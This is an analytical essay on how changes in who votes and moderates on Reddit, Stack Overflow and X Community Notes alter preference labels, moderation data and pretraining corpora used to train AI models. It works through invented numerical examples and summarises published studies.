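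The recipes also don't account for when people voted. The Stanford rule uses the time each comment was posted, but not the times of its votes. An answer from 2015 may have collected votes both before and after a walkout, and its score combines them. A change in the voters would therefore show up mainly in new answers, while most old answers that were ahead would stay ahead.

Replies that moderators remove drop out of the preference pairs. A thread with four replies and four different scores can produce six pairs, but if a moderator removes one reply, only three remain. Wang, Lin and colleagues noticed that Stack Exchange has few extremely short answers and suspected that strict moderation was the reason. Spangher and colleagues keep Reddit removals as a separate set of labels, not as the losing replies in vote pairs. From an ordinary set of pairs, a developer cannot tell whether a kind of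 bad answer is missing because nobody wrote it or because a volunteer deleted it.

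## How a change in voters and moderators changes preference labels

The label on a preference pair can reverse without any voter changing their mind if the people who favoured one answer stop voting, or if moderators stop removing replies that would have outscored it. No published study appears to have measured either effect after a moderators' walkout, so the argument for them relies on arithmetic and on research into related changes.

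### When some of the voters leave

Suppose readers choose between answers A and B. If group g casts a share w_g of the votes, and its members prefer A with probability p_g, then A's expected share of the vote is the sum over all groups:

s = Σ w_g × p_g

A composition change alters the weights w_g and leaves every p_g as it was.

In an invented example, experienced users cast 40% of the votes and favour A, a careful answer, over B with probability 0.8. Everyone else favours A with probability 0.4. A's expected share of the vote is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56, so A gets the label "better". The table shows what happens as experienced users leave and everyone else keeps voting as before. The last column gives the chance that B wins if 101 people vote independently.

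| Experienced users who leave | Their share of the remaining votes | A's expected share | Chance that B gets the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.56 | 11% |
| 22% | 34% | 0.54 | 23% |
| Half | 25% | 0.50 | 50% |
| Three quarters | 14% | 0.46 | 81% |

All these numbers are invented except the 22%, which is the fall in daily active users among people who had used Reddit's third-party apps. Those people were not necessarily experienced voters, and nobody knows how they voted.

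A loss of 22% leaves A ahead on average, but it doubles the share of such pairs in which B gets the label. A developer's training set of thousands of pairs would therefore reflect some of the change long before the typical label switched from A to B.

The expected label reverses only if the groups disagree about which answer is better. In the example, A loses its majority when experienced users cast less than a quarter of the votes. If just 51% of the other voters preferred A, it would keep its majority even after every experienced user had left. The effect should therefore be strongest where newcomers like an answer that experienced users know is wrong, and weak where anyone can see which answer works. The most important unknown in the calculation is how often the two groups disagree in this way.

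The formula also simplifies how forums work, since readers usually vote on each answer separately and a high score can attract more votes. The weights are shares of votes, not of people, so losing one person who votes on fifty answers a day matters more than losing several who rarely vote.

### When moderators stop removing replies

Moderators also decide which replies remain for others to vote on. On AskHistorians, they remove the jokes and short answers that would otherwise collect votes before a historian finishes writing. According to Gilbert, they remove Holocaust denial for the same reason, since a falsehood takes less time to write than a correction. They now also remove AI-generated answers.

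In an invented thread with four replies, a joke posted after five minutes has 900 points, and a two-sentence answer posted after fifteen minutes has 400. One historian's answer, posted after four hours, has 120, and another's, posted after six hours, has 250. If the moderators remove the joke and the short answer, the thread yields one preference pair, in which the historian's answer with 250 points beats the one with 120. If they remove nothing, the same voters with the same tastes produce six pairs, and in four of them a shallow reply beats a historian's answer.

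Some developers' filters would catch this. For *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) kept a pair of Reddit comments only if the later comment had at least twice the score of the earlier one, and they dropped pairs in which one comment had more than five times as many sentences as the other. These rules would discard all the pairs with the joke or the short answer and keep the pair of historians. A developer who accepted any difference in score would keep all six pairs.

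Filtering the data cannot recover votes that readers never cast. Someone who sees a joke with 900 points may not scroll down to a historian's answer, and historians who expect this may stop writing. A fluent AI answer is even harder to filter out than a joke, because it can be as long as an expert's.

Removals also affect who stays. AskHistorians users increasingly accuse one another of being bots, and Gilbert reports that the targets are often real experts, including a famous historian who had long taken part. The moderators delete public accusations because they can drive people away. If the moderators stopped deleting them, the subreddit could lose some of its best writers and voters. However, Gilbert has also seen people withdraw after moderators wrongly flagged them for using AI.

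### Who is allowed to vote

A site can change who votes without losing any voters, as Stack Overflow did when it opened voting to newcomers in 2025. The Stack Exchange network has over 100 million visitors a month, according to Wu and colleagues, so opening the vote could in principle add far more voters than any strike would remove. One possible objection to opening it is that a reputation requirement helps keep unreliable voters from ranking answers.

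If nobody in the example above left but votes from everyone else doubled, experienced users would cast 25% of the votes and A's share would fall to 0.50, the same as if half the experienced users had left.

Whether this makes the labels worse depends on what the new voters know. Reputation shows that other users liked someone's posts, not that the person understands every question they vote on. A newcomer who has just run the code in an answer may judge it better than a veteran who only skimmed it. The concern about inexperienced voters is strongest for mistakes that take experience to notice, such as code that works but leaves a security hole.

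Stack Overflow's old rules also required far more reputation to downvote than to upvote, so new users could upvote wrong answers before they could downvote them. Suppose a wrong answer has 20 upvotes and 12 downvotes, for a score of 8, while a correct answer has a score of 10. If half of the downvoters leave and their votes are lost, the wrong answer's score rises to 14, above the correct answer's, even if the correct answer keeps all its votes. After a walkout by experienced users, scores on a site with these rules would probably become too high as well as less reliable.

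### Communities reward different answers

The composition effect requires groups with different preferences, and there is good evidence that Reddit's communities differ in this way. Kumar and colleagues collected about 1.4 million preference pairs from 187 subreddits in five subject areas, choosing communities that discuss similar topics under different norms. For example, r/AskHistorians and r/History get similar questions, but only r/AskHistorians requires detailed answers with sources.

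They trained one reward model on the questions and answers alone, and another on the subreddit's name as well. They then trained two language models in the same way and asked GPT-4 which model's answer would get more upvotes in that subreddit.

| Subject | Reward model's accuracy without the name (%) | With the name (%) | Comparisons won by the language model with the name (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
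| Finance | 65.7 | 66.0 | 56.7 |
| Science | 66.1 | 66.2 | 55.6 |
| History | 64.1 | 65.2 | 62.3 |
| Politics | 63.4 | 64.2 | 59.7 |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3 | 64.5 | 55.0 |

When the researchers gave the language model a random subreddit's name instead of the correct one, it won only 41% to 48% of comparisons with the version given the correct name. Human judges preferred the model with the subreddit's name in 46.5% of cases and the one without it in 37.1%. The advantage was largest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%, but the results for history were mixed. Many of the judges did not belong to the community whose taste they were predicting.

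The gains in the reward models' accuracy are small, at most 1.2 percentage points. One reason is that a question often reveals which subreddit it was posted in, and the subreddit's name helped less when it did. Much of what earns upvotes may also be the same across subreddits. Either way, the result suggests that replacing one subreddit's voters with another's would leave many labels unchanged.

Votes and moderation are also hard to separate in this data. The winning answers on r/AskHistorians reflect what its moderators left up as well as what its members like. The two can conflict, since Weld and colleagues found that in most kinds of subreddit, heavier removal went with more criticism of moderators. Because Reddit publishes only vote totals, Kumar and colleagues also had to treat each subreddit as having a single set of preferences, so they could not measure how much its experienced members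 differ from its newcomers.

*ValueScope* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing the effect of departures. It studied 13 subreddits using comments from 2019 to 2023. A language model rewrote real comments to be, for example, more or less humorous while keeping the same content. A second model, trained on the subreddit's actual votes, predicted how the change would affect the score. In tests on real comments, the second model picked the higher-scoring of two comments about 74% of the time.

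In 2021 some members of r/wallstreetbets, a subreddit for risky share trading, set up r/wallstreetbetsnew because they disliked the culture of the original. One complained that the moderators of r/wallstreetbets were steering discussion away from popular stocks such as GameStop. Afterwards the predicted rewards in r/wallstreetbets shifted towards humour and away from supportiveness, while the new subreddit came to resemble more serious investing forums.

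The composition effect would produce this if the people who left were the ones who upvoted serious, supportive comments. But this is a single case, and the surge of interest in GameStop in early 2021 brought many newcomers to r/wallstreetbets, who could have changed the votes even if nobody had left. Park and colleagues did not track who voted.

They did find that people adapt to the community they are in. Users of r/wallstreetbets wrote more politely and formally, and joked less, when they commented in r/stocks. If people also vote differently in different communities, a group's preferences are not as fixed as the formula assumes. The voters who remain after a walkout might gradually adopt new standards, which would add to the effect of the change in composition or partly cancel it.

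### How votes affect what people write next

A change in voters can also alter the answers themselves, because people respond to feedback. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2025) studied 100 subreddits between May and September 2020. It compared users whose post scored in the top quarter for its subreddit with users whose post scored in the bottom half, matching the groups on earlier scores, posting rates, removals and other measures.

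Over the next two weeks, the highly upvoted authors' posts scored 57% higher than they otherwise would have, by the study's estimate. These authors also posted 2.2% more often, and moderators removed their posts 2.6% less often. Both of these changes were larger for newcomers.

The 57% figure probably overstates how much praise improves writing. Matching cannot capture everything that makes someone a good contributor, and a person who has just written a popular post may be better at writing posts than their earlier record suggests. A higher score also shows only that voters liked a post. The changes in posting and removals are too small to change a subreddit much within two weeks. They could matter more over years, particularly if voters who reward careful answers leave and new contributors learn from the voters who remain.

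### Counting agreement between people who usually disagree

One possible remedy is to give more weight to agreement across groups than to the total number of votes. X, formerly Twitter, does this in Community Notes, where volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes. The original majority rule counted a note as helpful if at least 84% of raters said it was, so a large group of like-minded raters could get notes published on its own.

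On 28 February 2022 the company replaced this rule with a "bridging" algorithm. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, give the formula it uses to predict how rater u will rate note n:

r̂ = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how lenient the rater is. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from who has agreed with whom in the past. The term i_n is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. X shows the note if i_n is at least 0.40.

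The algorithm fits these values by minimising its squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. The penalty is five times heavier for μ, i_u and i_n than for the viewpoint numbers, so i_n stays low if viewpoint can explain a note's support.

The earlier example shows why this could help. Place experienced users at +1 on the scale and everyone else at −1, set μ and i_u to zero, and ignore the penalty for now. Answer A's approval rates of 0.8 and 0.4 give two equations:

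i + f = 0.8
i − f = 0.4

For A, the solution is i = 0.6 and f = 0.2. For B, approval rates of 0.2 and 0.6 give i = 0.4. The equations don't include the sizes of the groups, so A still beats B by 0.6 to 0.4 after three quarters of the experienced users have left, whereas under simple voting their departure reversed the label.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared Community Notes in the eight months before the switch and the seven months after it. Contributors' inferred viewpoints became less sharply divided into two camps. The same was true of people active in both periods, so new contributors cannot fully explain the change. However, the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%, and fewer notes received a verdict.

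The evidence that the notes improved is weak. Independent judges gave 80 notes from after the switch an average score of 28.8, compared with 15.5 for 80 earlier ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .155). The study also had no comparison group, and Community Notes was growing and changing in other ways at the time.

### If one side leaves

Bridging can correct for a group's decline only if some of its members remain. If every experienced user in the example leaves, only one equation remains for answer A, i − f = 0.4, and it has infinitely many solutions. The penalty then favors the solution that attributes five sixths of the approval to viewpoint, which gives A a helpfulness of about 0.07 and B 0.10. B is now ahead, but both scores are far below the 0.40 threshold, so the system would publish neither answer. The real algorithm would also re-estimate everyone's viewpoint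 and might find a new division among the remaining users.

In simulations from *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the Community Notes algorithm let through fewer unhelpful notes when raters came from both sides of a divide. It was also very accurate when all 2,000 simulated raters rated all 2,000 notes, wrongly holding back only about 1% of helpful ones, but real raters see only a small fraction of the notes.

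A partial departure can instead make some notes easier to publish. Chuai and colleagues studied 43,782 notes that X had displayed, 30.2% of which later lost their helpful status and disappeared. After a note appeared, raters who usually agreed with its author became more supportive, while those who usually disagreed became more negative. When the researchers reran the algorithm without the opponents' ratings, helpfulness scores rose, most of all for the notes that had disappeared.

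Chuai and colleagues conclude that polarised rating explains the disappearances more than poor quality does. The rerun alone can't establish this, because removing a note's critics would tend to raise its score whether or not they were right. But Chuai and colleagues also found that the opponents turned against notes that cited high-quality sources, which makes it less likely that the opponents were mainly catching errors.

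Losing a few very active raters can change which notes are classed as helpful. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) reran the Community Notes algorithm on ratings from about 1.3 million people. When they removed the ten most active raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3%) lost their helpful status. The most active tenth of raters were also more politically polarised than the rest. The simulation held everyone else's behaviour constant, but in reality other volunteers might have rated more notes to fill the gap.

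Even with bridging, Community Notes depends on a small core of volunteers, as Reddit's moderation teams do. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), the top 1% of Community Notes raters supply 23.1% of ratings, and the top 10% supply 61.5%.

### Fewer human writers and a model trained on ratings

*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025, since updated) reports that 1,408,000 people had written or rated at least one note by June 2026, up from 930,000 in December 2024. That total can only rise, so it is a poor measure of current activity. About 605,000 people take part in a month, and roughly 40,000 of them write notes.

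Writers are leaving sooner. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still contributing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. Indicator (2025), a publication about online deception, found that the number of notes fell by 26% and the number of monthly authors by 8.4% between the first ten months of 2024 and the same period of 2025.

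Encouragement may not solve this. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared new authors whose first note scored just above the 0.40 threshold for publication with those whose first note fell just short. It was unclear whether publication made people more likely to write again. This comparison is stricter than the one Lambert and colleagues made on Reddit, although having a note published is a different reward from receiving upvotes.

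AI has taken over much of the writing of Community Notes. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed that language models write notes alongside people while human raters keep the final decision. The ratings would also train the models, a method they named reinforcement learning from community feedback. The training is meant to teach a model to write notes that people with different views find helpful. A reward model trained on simple vote totals would not necessarily favor such notes.

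X has since built such a writer, called Community Writer. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that it uses community input in training and when it drafts, evaluates and deletes notes, and that it produces 52% of the notes rated helpful. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, puts the figure at 55% for September 2026 and adds that X itself runs the six accounts involved.

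Human raters still decide which notes X displays, but there are too few of them. DiResta reports that 88% of all notes are waiting for more ratings. If raters from one side left, even fewer notes would get a verdict. A model trained on the verdicts would then learn mainly from subjects on which the remaining raters agreed.

Reddit or Stack Exchange could try bridging on their own votes, but outside developers could not, because the method requires a record of how each person voted on many items and both sites publish only totals. X publishes such records for Community Notes under anonymous identifiers. Many forum answers also receive only one or two votes, while Community Notes requires at least five ratings before it gives a note a verdict.

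Bridging measures agreement, which is not the same as accuracy. It suits political disputes, where support from both sides is a sign that a note is fair. But on a programming site, a correct answer that only specialists understand might win little support from anyone else, and the algorithm would attribute the specialists' approval to their viewpoint.

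## How removals and bans become training labels and automated rules

AI developers can use moderators' decisions in three ways. They can train a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to predict which comments moderators would remove. They can copy a site after moderators have cleaned it up, so their copy lacks the removed posts. They can also give a language model a community's written rules and use it to identify posts that break them, a service Reddit began offering to subreddits in 2026. If the moderators leave, the first two uses gradually come to reflect their successors' decisions, but the written rules may stay in force unchanged.

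### What a removal records

To build a set of labels, a researcher collects comments, checks later which ones moderators have removed, and marks those as rule-breaking and the rest as acceptable. Getting the text of the removed comments is hard. Baker and Kadiyala (2026), in *A System for Dynamically Tracking Content Moderation on Reddit*, explain that researchers used to rely on outside archives, which legal disputes and policy changes have made almost unusable. Their software instead saves posts as users create them and tracks what happens to them. It also collects information about the moderation team, which the old archives lacked, so a researcher could check whether a removal came before or after a change of moderators. However, the software depends on Reddit's official API, which the company plans to close to the public in March 2027, according to Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes*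 (2026), which republishes Reddit's announcements.

Most removals do not record a person's judgement of a particular post. According to a Reddit transparency report, moderators removed over 81 million posts and comments in one reporting period, and automated systems handled 68.6% of these removals. People made the other 25 million or so by hand. The total includes posts that were merely off-topic or badly formatted. For example, *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how posts in r/relationshipadvice must give the age and gender of both people in a set format. A classifier trained on that subreddit's removals would partly learn to detect formatting errors, such as missing brackets.

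Other removals don't depend on the text. Some subreddits block posts from new accounts or from accounts with little karma, the points users earn from upvotes. Social Media Today reports that Reddit has called these thresholds "invisible barriers". If a newcomer and a regular post the same sentence, a dataset could include one copy labeled as rule-breaking and the other as acceptable.

A moderator's stated reason would make the label clearer, but a language model may now have suggested that reason. In March 2026 Reddit began showing moderators suggested reasons based on the post and the subreddit's existing list. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that moderators were divided, and that one complained of "AI crap I have to scroll past". Moderators who accept a suggestion without much thought would record the model's output as their own judgment.

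Bans are even harder to use as labels, because they apply to a person, and most of what that person wrote may have been acceptable. But a ban can feed directly into an automated rule. Reddit, for example, gives moderators a tool that detects people who return under a new account after a ban. A departed team's ban can presumably keep blocking someone the new team would have welcomed.

### The same comment under different teams

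A removal reflects the standard one moderation team applied at the time. The table shows how three teams might treat the same comments in an invented home-repair subreddit.

| Comment | Original team | Stricter replacement | Looser replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I sell a tool for this, link in my profile" | Removed | Removed | Kept |
| "Just call a plumber" | Kept | Removed | Kept |
| A threat against another user | Removed | Removed | Removed |

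The three teams agree only on how to label the threat. A classifier trained on any one team's decisions would work well on threats for the other two, but by their standards it would make mistakes on advertising and lazy answers.

Mixing data from two teams causes a different problem. Suppose the original team removed 90% of comments like the first one, and the looser team removes 20%. A classifier trained on equal numbers from each will learn to give such comments a 55% chance of removal (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2), so if it flags everything above 50%, it will flag them all. Once the looser team supplies more than 57% of the examples, the prediction falls below 50% and the classifier flags none of them, even though neither team's standards have changed. As with Stack Overflow's deleted answers, a developer can separate the two standards only if the dataset includes dates.

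The same post can receive different labels even from a single moderation team. One subreddit that banned self-promotion let members share their own projects on "Promo Friday", so a post that broke the rules on Thursday was allowed the next day. The example comes from *Collective Intelligence Online* (Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026), a study of 13 communities on Reddit, Discord and three other platforms by researchers from Google's technology incubator Jigsaw and the consultancy ReD Associates. They spent two to four hours with each of 26 moderators and 13 ordinary members. Moderators commonly looked at a user's profile, earlier posts and neighbouring threads before deciding whether to remove something, and some searched the web. A dataset that contains only the comment and its label omits all of this context.

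Abonizio and colleagues also watched moderators negotiate hard cases in private chats. They describe these disagreements but do not measure how common they were. Their frequency matters because it limits how accurate a classifier can appear. Suppose each moderator independently has a 92% chance of following the team's usual view on any case. Two moderators would then agree on about 85% of cases (0.92² + 0.08²). A classifier that always predicted the usual view would still be marked wrong on about 8% of cases, because the moderator who handled them departed from that view.

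Removal data also leaves out much of what good moderators do. The Jigsaw study distinguishes "shielding" (removing harmful posts and people) from "shepherding" (coaching members and reinforcing the community's norms). Many moderators found shepherding the most meaningful part of the work. If the moderators who did it left, members' posts might slowly get worse, while a dataset of removals would at first look much the same.

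### Posts that vanish without a label

A developer who copies a subreddit after moderators have cleaned it benefits from their decisions without seeing them. Suppose users write 1,000 comments, of which 100 break the rules. If the moderators remove 90 of the 100, the copy contains 910 comments, 1.1% of which break the rules. If a looser team removes only 30, the copy contains 970, and the share rises to 7.2%. The looser team also leaves a classifier developer with a third as many examples of removed comments. A developer who needed a better filter to make up for the lost moderation would therefore have less data to train one.

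Reddit's staff and software also shape the copy, because they enforce sitewide rules. In July 2026 the company announced that it was using language models to catch coordinated spam and was finding about 25,000 more spam posts and comments a day than before. The average time between detecting hateful or violent content and acting on it had fallen from hours to under five seconds. A program that collected new posts every few minutes would now miss many that it would previously have saved.

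Reddit also reported that it had more than tripled its enforcement against hate and violence while cutting false positives (removals of legitimate posts) by over 40%, but it did not give the underlying numbers in the announcement. If the 40% refers to the share of removals that were mistaken, the number of legitimate posts removed could still have risen by about 80% (3 × 0.6 = 1.8). These systems would keep working during a moderators' strike, so less spam and abuse would probably get through during a strike in 2026 than during the one in 2023. They would not enforce a subreddit's own standards, such as AskHistorians' requirement for detailed answers.

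### Guidance before a post exists

Reddit can also stop a bad post before anyone submits it. Moderators use a feature called Post Guidance to write rules that the site checks while a user is drafting. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an intervention. On r/AskReddit, for example, a rule can run whenever the user edits the title (the trigger), check whether the title lacks a question mark at the end (the condition), and if so, show a message that blocks submission (the intervention).

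The best evidence that automation can help moderators is a trial of this feature, published in 2025. Over 63 days, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues randomly assigned 97,616 people who had started a post in one of 33 subreddits either to see the guidance or not. They followed each person for 28 days.

| Outcome | Change with guidance |
|---|---|
| Posts started | −5.7% |
| Posts submitted | −13% |
| Posts still up after 72 hours | +5.8% |
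| Posts that users reported | −9.4% |
| Posts AutoModerator removed | −34.9% |
| Comments received | +28.6% |
| Upvotes received | +36.1% |

People submitted fewer posts, but more of them survived. Reports and automatic removals fell, which saves moderators work because they review both. The number of posts moderators removed by hand did not change significantly, so the feature didn't replace the judgement that only people supplied. It also didn't make users more active in other ways. It worked about equally well for newcomers and veterans, and surviving posts rose most where moderators had relied heavily on AutoModerator or had written many guidance rules.

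Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. The increases in comments and upvotes are harder to interpret because both groups posted in the same subreddits and competed for the same readers. Some of the extra attention may have come at the expense of posts by people without guidance, in which case the gain would shrink once everyone had the feature. Two of the four researchers also worked at Reddit during the study. The subreddits had volunteered and had help setting up their rules, whereas a subreddit whose moderators had just quit would have nobody to write new ones.

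Post Guidance also changes what outsiders can collect. When a user corrects or abandons a draft, there is no removed post to use as an example of rule-breaking. A 35% fall in AutoModerator's removals therefore means fewer labels, even though users may be making the same mistakes. Anyone who compared removals before and after a subreddit adopted the feature could wrongly conclude that its moderators had become more lenient. Reddit has continued to expand the feature, which by March 2026 also checked the titles of image posts.

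### From keywords to the intent of a rule

AutoModerator, or Automod, works by matching patterns. MIT Technology Review (2019) described a study in which Shagun Jhaver, a researcher and Reddit moderator, and three colleagues moderated several subreddits and interviewed 16 other moderators. They found that Automod could save time, but people still had to correct its mistakes.

Rules Hub, the language-model tool that Reddit announced on 5 August 2026, is meant to handle rules that cannot be expressed as keywords. Moderators write each rule in plain language and can have suspected violations hidden behind a filter, queued or removed. They can test a rule on older posts before switching it on, and check the logs to see why it was triggered.

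According to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026), Rules Hub will eventually take over Automod's enforcement work, along with Post and Comment Guidance and Reddit's safety filters. Automod's other functions will remain, although some accounts of the announcement suggested that Reddit was abolishing it. Reddit promised not to change existing enforcement until it and the moderators had tested the replacements.

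Moderators have good reason to want those tests. In the news brief *Reddit mods*, Scott quotes a moderator who said that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules and that "Automod is load bearing". Reddit's vice-president of community conceded that Rules Hub was "not even close" to replacing Automod, but said that migration remained the goal. One moderator's experience cannot establish how many rules the tool covers in other subreddits, but Horne reports that Reddit itself did not consider it ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

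The rollout has mostly covered easier cases so far. In August Reddit gave Rules Hub to newly created subreddits, starting with those opened since 5 July. In September it added communities with no Automod rules and moderators who had signed up for early access. New subreddits have few customs, and communities without Automod rules have no automated system to replace. Success in these communities would be weak evidence that Rules Hub can work in a subreddit with 20 million members and ten years of exceptions to its rules.

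Reddit does not appear to have published an error rate for Rules Hub or said what data its model learned from. The training data matters because a model that learned from past removals may carry over the standards of moderators who have since left, while one that works only from the written rule would not learn them that way.

An error rate would be hard to define even if Reddit wanted to publish one, because someone has to decide which answers are correct, and the departed team and its replacement might disagree. Jigsaw's developers had this problem with a similar prototype, which scores comments against guidelines that moderators write in ordinary language. They lacked consistent benchmarks for most kinds of rule-breaking other than toxicity. Jigsaw has tested the prototype with a large platform, but the published study includes no accuracy figures.

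### When the rules outlast the moderators

After a walkout, a system like Rules Hub could limit the damage by continuing to enforce the old team's rules. A moderator at Jigsaw's workshop suggested a similar use for a local community in an area prone to natural disasters. The whole team might lose its connection during a hurricane, and the moderator thought an overzealous AI would be acceptable until the team returned.

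This argument becomes weaker the longer the moderators are away. If a community allows self-promotion in its Friday thread but its written rule is just "no self-promotion", a language model may remove every post in that thread. A person who knew the custom would leave them alone. Unless someone reads the logs, notices the mistake and rewrites the rule, the error will repeat every week, and any model trained on the removals will learn a rule that the community never had.

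Updates to the Rules Hub model can also change labels, regardless of who moderates. In September 2026 Reddit improved the model to handle more kinds of rule, and warned that some rules it had previously turned off might become active. It promised to contact the affected communities first. Identical posts made in the same subreddit before and after such an update could get different labels, even under the same moderators and the same written rule. An update can also reach thousands of subreddits in the same month, while a moderator's resignation affects only the few they worked in. To measure the effect of departures, a researcher would therefore need to know which version of the model was running on each date.

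Communities may also differ less from one another. Two teams of volunteers can read "be civil" in different ways, and a classifier trained on their removals would pick up the difference. If both use Rules Hub and leave the wording as it is, the same model interprets it for both. They could restore the difference by writing more detailed rules, but Abonizio and colleagues found that much of what moderators know is hard for them to put into words.

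### A limit on moderating large communities

Reddit has also changed who makes the decisions. In September 2025 it announced that nobody would be allowed to moderate more than five communities with over 100,000 weekly visitors, Asianet Newsable reports. The change was set for 31 March 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Reddit is retiring r/popular* (2025).

Reddit expected the limit to affect 0.1% of active moderators, according to Briefly's *Reddit is dropping subscriber counts on subreddits*. That would be only about 22 of the 21,522 active moderators that Li and colleagues identified in their study of Reddit's volunteer labour, though the number of moderators has probably grown since 2020. However, each affected moderator helped to run at least six of the site's busier communities. The limit's effect on moderation depends on how much of the work in those communities these people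 actually did.

Reddit argued that letting one person moderate an unlimited number of large communities was not "sustainable". Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, gave another reason for a limit in a December 2025 post, *Beyond the Front Page of the Internet*. He wrote that subreddits thrive when they differ, and that "distinct communities require distinct leaders". By this argument, the limit should make removals more varied across subreddits, whereas a shared language model could make them more alike.

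Users on independent forums who discussed a copy of the post disagreed about the likely results. One called the limit the only good thing Reddit had done in a very long time. Another asked who else would have the time, since the work is unpaid. A third supported the limit but warned that most replacements promoted in a hurry would be lazier and more arbitrary than the people they replaced. That user also thought the long preparation showed that Reddit could not have coped if the moderators it threatened in 2023 had all walked out. This is speculation, since a company can take six months over a planned change and still act quickly in an emergency.

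The limit could help researchers with a question that the 2023 protest left open, because it required some experienced moderators to give up large communities by a known date, with no simultaneous blackout or change in the written rules. Researchers could compare removals in the communities these moderators left with removals in similar communities that kept their teams. The moderators had months to prepare, so the study would have to start well before March 2026 and exclude communities that adopted Rules Hub soon afterwards. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

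## How changes in a community reach pretraining text

Models get most of their general knowledge from pretraining data, which is much larger than any set of preference pairs or removal labels. When moderators leave a community, its contribution to that data can shrink, come from different people, or include more text written by language models. All three changes were under way before the disputes of 2023, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT about six months earlier. The effect of the moderators' departure is therefore hard to isolate.

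### From a forum to a training corpus

The fullest descriptions of how developers build a corpus come from projects that publish all their data. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of eight terabytes of text from 30 sources. The team downloaded Stack Exchange from dumps that users had uploaded to the Internet Archive, and English Wikipedia from its official dumps. Their other discussion text came from the code-hosting site GitHub and from chat logs of the Ubuntu software community. They accepted only text in the public domain or under an open licence, and Reddit is not among their sources.

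In the pretraining data, Stack Exchange answers were kept in the order the site displays them. That order usually depends on votes, so a change in who votes could alter which answer a model is trained on first.

The researchers then filtered out text in other languages, text that a classifier rated as toxic, and badly scanned documents. They ran a general quality classifier only on web pages. None of these filters checks whether a programming answer works, so most of the quality control on Stack Exchange text had to come from the site's users before anyone downloaded it.

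They then removed duplicates, which they defined as documents sharing more than 90% of their 20-grams, or runs of 20 consecutive words. This catches simple copies, but a spammer can easily avoid it. A 60-word advertisement contains 41 such runs, and changing one word in the middle alters 20 of them. The two versions then share only 51% of their runs, so both stay in the corpus, although a moderator would immediately recognise the second as a copy.

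Finally, developers decide how often to repeat each source. Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model on each of the larger sources and gave more weight to the sources that produced better models. They aimed to repeat each source at most six times in a training run of one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

*K2-V2* (2025), the report on another open model, instead describes using the number of copies of a document as a rough sign of quality. A web page with 101 to 1,000 copies counts eight times, and one with more than 1,000 counts ten times. This rewards pages that many sites chose to reproduce, but it could also reward an advertisement that nobody deleted from hundreds of forums, unless another filter caught it first. For sources outside the general web crawl, any document that appears more than once counts double. Stack Exchange makes up 0.49% of the resulting mix, Wikipedia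 0.90%, and an extended Wikipedia collection another 0.88%.

Developers often finish pretraining on a smaller, better selection of text, so these percentages may understate the influence of well-kept sites, such as forums, that are chosen for it. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a first stage of 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by a 100-billion-token stage that combines the best of the earlier text with practice problems and other task data. Kandpal and colleagues also finished training on a subset of high-quality sources.

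### When Reddit's votes chose the web pages

OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose web pages for training GPT-2, its 2019 language model. It collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least 3 karma. The training text came from the linked pages, not the Reddit discussions about them.

The three-karma threshold for collecting links from Reddit was low. A post starts with one point, so two more upvotes than downvotes were enough, and a spammer with two spare accounts could supply them. Keeping bad links out therefore depended on moderators removing them before anyone collected them. If moderators had stopped doing this, more advertising would probably have qualified. A blackout would instead have cut off new links from the closed subreddits.

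The rule is now mostly of historical interest. The newer corpora described above rely on classifiers, test models and counts of copies.

### Fewer posts on Stack Overflow

Because moderators delete posts and close questions, a walkout should at first leave a site with more text. Any loss would come later, if people who wrote good answers get tired of the unmoderated posts and leave.

The large fall in Stack Overflow's posts had a different cause. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared the site with four others on which ChatGPT should have had less effect. Two were mathematics sites, because the free version of ChatGPT was poor at advanced mathematics. The others were Russian and Chinese programming sites, because ChatGPT was officially unavailable in both countries. The data ran from January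 2022 to the end of May 2023, and the researchers fitted this difference-in-differences model:

log(posts) = α_p + λ_t + β × Treated

α_p accounts for each site p's usual level of activity, and λ_t accounts for anything that affected all the sites in week t, such as a holiday. Treated is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise. The estimate of β was −0.163, so posts on Stack Overflow fell by 15% on average relative to the other sites (1 − e^−0.163 = 0.15). The effect grew as more people used ChatGPT, and reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. The true effect may be larger, since people in Russia and China could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network.

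The number of questions and answers posted each week fell from around 60,000 to 40,000 in six months. Before that, it had been falling by about 7,000 a year.

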